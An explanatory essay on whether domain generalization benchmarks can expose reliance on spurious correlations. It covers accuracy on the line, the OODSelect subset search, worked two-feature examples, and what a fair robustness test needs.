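Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line reflects the choice of test sets. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that use every association in the training data still do well in its new environments. Such a benchmark cannot show whether a method removes reliance on shortcuts. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, a suitable test must reverse the association between the non-causal features and the outcome, or make its signal sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

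A classifier with two features shows why. Let the outcome Y be 1 or −1. The stable feature is Y plus noise in every environment, and the spurious feature is mY plus noise, where m is 1 in training and may differ elsewhere. Both noise terms are normal with variance 1. The classifier predicts the sign of

stable feature + t · spurious feature

so t measures its reliance on the shortcut. Multiplied by Y, this score has mean 1 + tm and variance 1 + t². The prediction is right when the product is positive, so

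accuracy = Φ( (1 + tm) / √(1 + t²) )

| Reliance t | Training environment (m = 1) | Slightly weaker (m = 0.8) | No association (m = 0) | Reversed (m = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 87.8% | 83.4% | 76.7% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

If the association weakens slightly, the models keep their order, and accuracy after the shift rises with accuracy before it. If the association vanishes or reverses, the models' order reverses. The model with t = 1 does worse than the model that ignores the shortcut only if m falls below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, so the association can still help after losing more than half its strength.

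But the line disappears only if the models differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. Suppose they all have t = 1, but some extract the stable feature better, so that its average is 2Y instead of Y. In-distribution accuracy then rises from 92.1 to 98.3 percent, and accuracy under reversal rises from 50.0 to 76.0 percent. These models form a perfect rising line, even though the shortcut harms them all under reversal. If they had ignored it, the weaker models would have scored 84.1 percent and the stronger ones 97.7 percent in both environments. A rising line therefore does not prove that a shift is harmless. In 2023, Damien Teney and colleagues compared a more diverse selection of models and found other patterns in some real datasets.

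### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts such as a change of hospital. They found that most of the datasets show accuracy on the line and concluded that only a few are suitable for testing robustness to spurious associations.

*OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which new environments contain features that were absent in training, from correlation shift, in which familiar features have a different relation to the outcome. DomainBed's PACS and VLCS datasets mainly show diversity shift. A classifier trained on photographs may fail on sketches because it has never seen any, even if no spurious association has reversed.

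Colored MNIST meets the condition by construction, because the correlation between colour and label reverses in one environment. Zhou and colleagues group it with Waterbirds and CelebA as datasets whose shortcuts are simple and shift strongly. They contrast these shifts with the subtler, high-dimensional ones typical of DomainBed.

Even reversing a spurious association at test time exposes a shortcut only if the training data do not already contain the reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment remained far below the median when colour had its usual relation to the label in the new environment, but was much closer to the median when that relation was reversed, because models tested on one reversed environment could train on the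 other.

The usual test on a dataset may also fail to expose the dataset's spurious associations. Stanford HAI reported that Civil Comments contains such associations, but in a later study, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on the dataset had a correlation of 0.98 across many language models.

### Subsets where better models do worse

That later study looks for harm inside test sets that seem to show none. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect:

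1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same training environments.
2. Record which images or texts from the new environment each model classifies correctly.
3. Search for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between the models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is as low as possible.

There are too many subsets to check them all, so the search gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The next table shows the largest subset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is less sensitive to outliers than the Pearson correlation.

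| Test set | Correlation, full set | Share of cases in subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
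| PACS | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Only the X-ray subset contains more than half of its test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive in the PACS and hospital 5 subsets. They acknowledge that a subset as small as the one from PACS may be uninformative.

A search through thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation could easily find one by chance. To guard against this, 60 percent of the models were used to select the subset, 20 percent to choose the method's settings and the remaining 20 percent to calculate the correlations in the table. A subset that fitted only the quirks of the first group of models should not produce a negative correlation in the last group. All the models for a task share the same training data, so this control rules out chance patterns among models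 but not patterns caused by those data, such as spurious associations.

The models might still have made the same errors because their architectures were similar. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues selected X-rays using some families of networks and tested other families on that subset, the strength of the correlation changed, but they reached the same conclusion. Random subsets of the same size kept strong positive correlations, such as 0.84 for the X-rays. Selecting images that were unlike the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not reproduce the negative correlations either.

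They also tested whether the method merely selects difficult cases. Among the cases the models misclassified most often, the correlation was usually near zero. This control is weaker for hospital 5, where the 2,500 most misclassified images had a rank correlation of −0.74, compared with 0.26 for the OODSelect subset of the same size.

Differences in labelling are harder to rule out. If a new hospital labels certain images by a different rule, models that learned the old rule well will do worst on them, even if they use no shortcut. The five X-ray collections followed different annotation guidelines, so this may explain part of the result. The selected X-rays do show some medical pattern. They include more patients with certain conditions of the lung lining and a different share with support devices, but these differences do not identify the feature that misled the models.

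The size of a subset on which better models do worse is also a poor measure of how many cases a shortcut harms. Suppose every model correctly classifies the same 700 of 1,000 test images. On another 250, a weak model gets 100 right and a strong one gets 200. On the last 50, a shortcut misleads the strong model, which gets 20 right while the weak one gets 40. The strong model is more accurate on the full test set, at 92 percent to 84, but less accurate once the group of 250 is removed, at 96.0 percent to 98.7. The remaining subset has 750 images, but the shortcut harms the strong model on only 50 of them.

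MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at another. This refers to average accuracy over those patients, so the models were not necessarily worse for each of them. In the conference version of the study, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that the rising line "can be" an artifact of averaging, a weaker claim than the preprint's "is often".

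The negative correlations disappeared for vision-language models that had not been trained on the task. These models' accuracies on the selected images correlated positively with their accuracies on the original environments, at 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues do not consider this evidence of robustness, because either both sets were new to the models or both were in their training data.

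### How often harmful reversals occur

A defender of the existing benchmarks can accept all of this and still argue that a collection of naturally occurring shifts should contain harmful reversals only as often as they occur in deployment. If such reversals are rare, a benchmark made up entirely of them would favour models that give up useful information to guard against them. On this view, an association that holds across most real environments is not spurious for practical purposes.

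In the two-feature example, the model with t = 1 is 5.7 points more accurate than the one that ignores the shortcut when the association weakens slightly, and 34.1 points less accurate when the association reverses. If these are the only two possibilities, relying on the shortcut gives higher average accuracy unless more than about one new environment in seven is a reversal. A benchmark of reversals doesn't show how often reversals occur, and that frequency is just as hard to learn from datasets that researchers chose because they were available.

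Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer that average performance is too narrow a measure of harm. For example, an association between gender and occupation may appear in both the training and test data because both reflect the same society. A model that uses this association scores well overall but makes more errors for people who do not fit the pattern.

Much of the disagreement comes from using one benchmark for two purposes. Developers need a representative sample of environments to estimate how often shortcuts cause failures. To test whether a method removes a shortcut, researchers need an environment where using it is harmful, even if such environments are rare. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) likewise hold that the apparent contradictions between causal theory and benchmark results can be reconciled.

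### What a fair test needs

For the second purpose, *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) requires that ERM fail on a benchmark. If ERM already does as well as possible, no method can show an improvement. But results from datasets chosen because ERM fails on them cannot be used to estimate how often it fails elsewhere. ERM's failure also does not prove that a spurious association caused it, because unfamiliar inputs or harder cases can make ERM fail too.

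A reference model that cannot use the shortcut helps separate these causes. Zhou and colleagues trained one on greyscale images for a version of Colored MNIST.

| Training images | ERM | IRM | Greyscale reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

With 500 images, the shortcut lowered ERM's score in the new environment by 13 points, and with 2,000 it lowered it by 3. IRM's lead over ERM also shrank from 3 points to 1, and a 1-point difference is about the variation between training runs. The same method can therefore look useful or pointless depending on the sample size used in the comparison.

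Researchers should vary the spurious association across training environments, tune without test outcomes, and report results for each environment separately. Stanford HAI similarly warns about averaging over datasets, because several easy successes can hide one clear failure.

When the shortcuts are known, researchers can check a benchmark against them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, compared benchmark results with documented failures of question-answering models. If a benchmark ranks a model as robust when it still depends on a known shortcut, the benchmark is not measuring what its users assume.

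Artificial reversals such as Colored MNIST give researchers control but may not resemble the data a model will be used on. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues therefore recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events outside the researchers' control that change some relations in the data. They give a pandemic as an example. In the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai, a portable scan was a sign of a very sick inpatient. If a hospital began to use portable scanners for most patients to limit infection, that sign would become much weaker, but an inflamed lung would look the same.

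Such events usually change several things at once. A pandemic also brings a new cause of pneumonia and changes which patients come to hospital and which ones doctors test. To use the event to test whether a model relies on shortcuts, researchers would need outcomes from patients chosen without regard to hospital attendance or testing. They would also need evidence that the same visible signs on a scan still indicate the same diagnosis.
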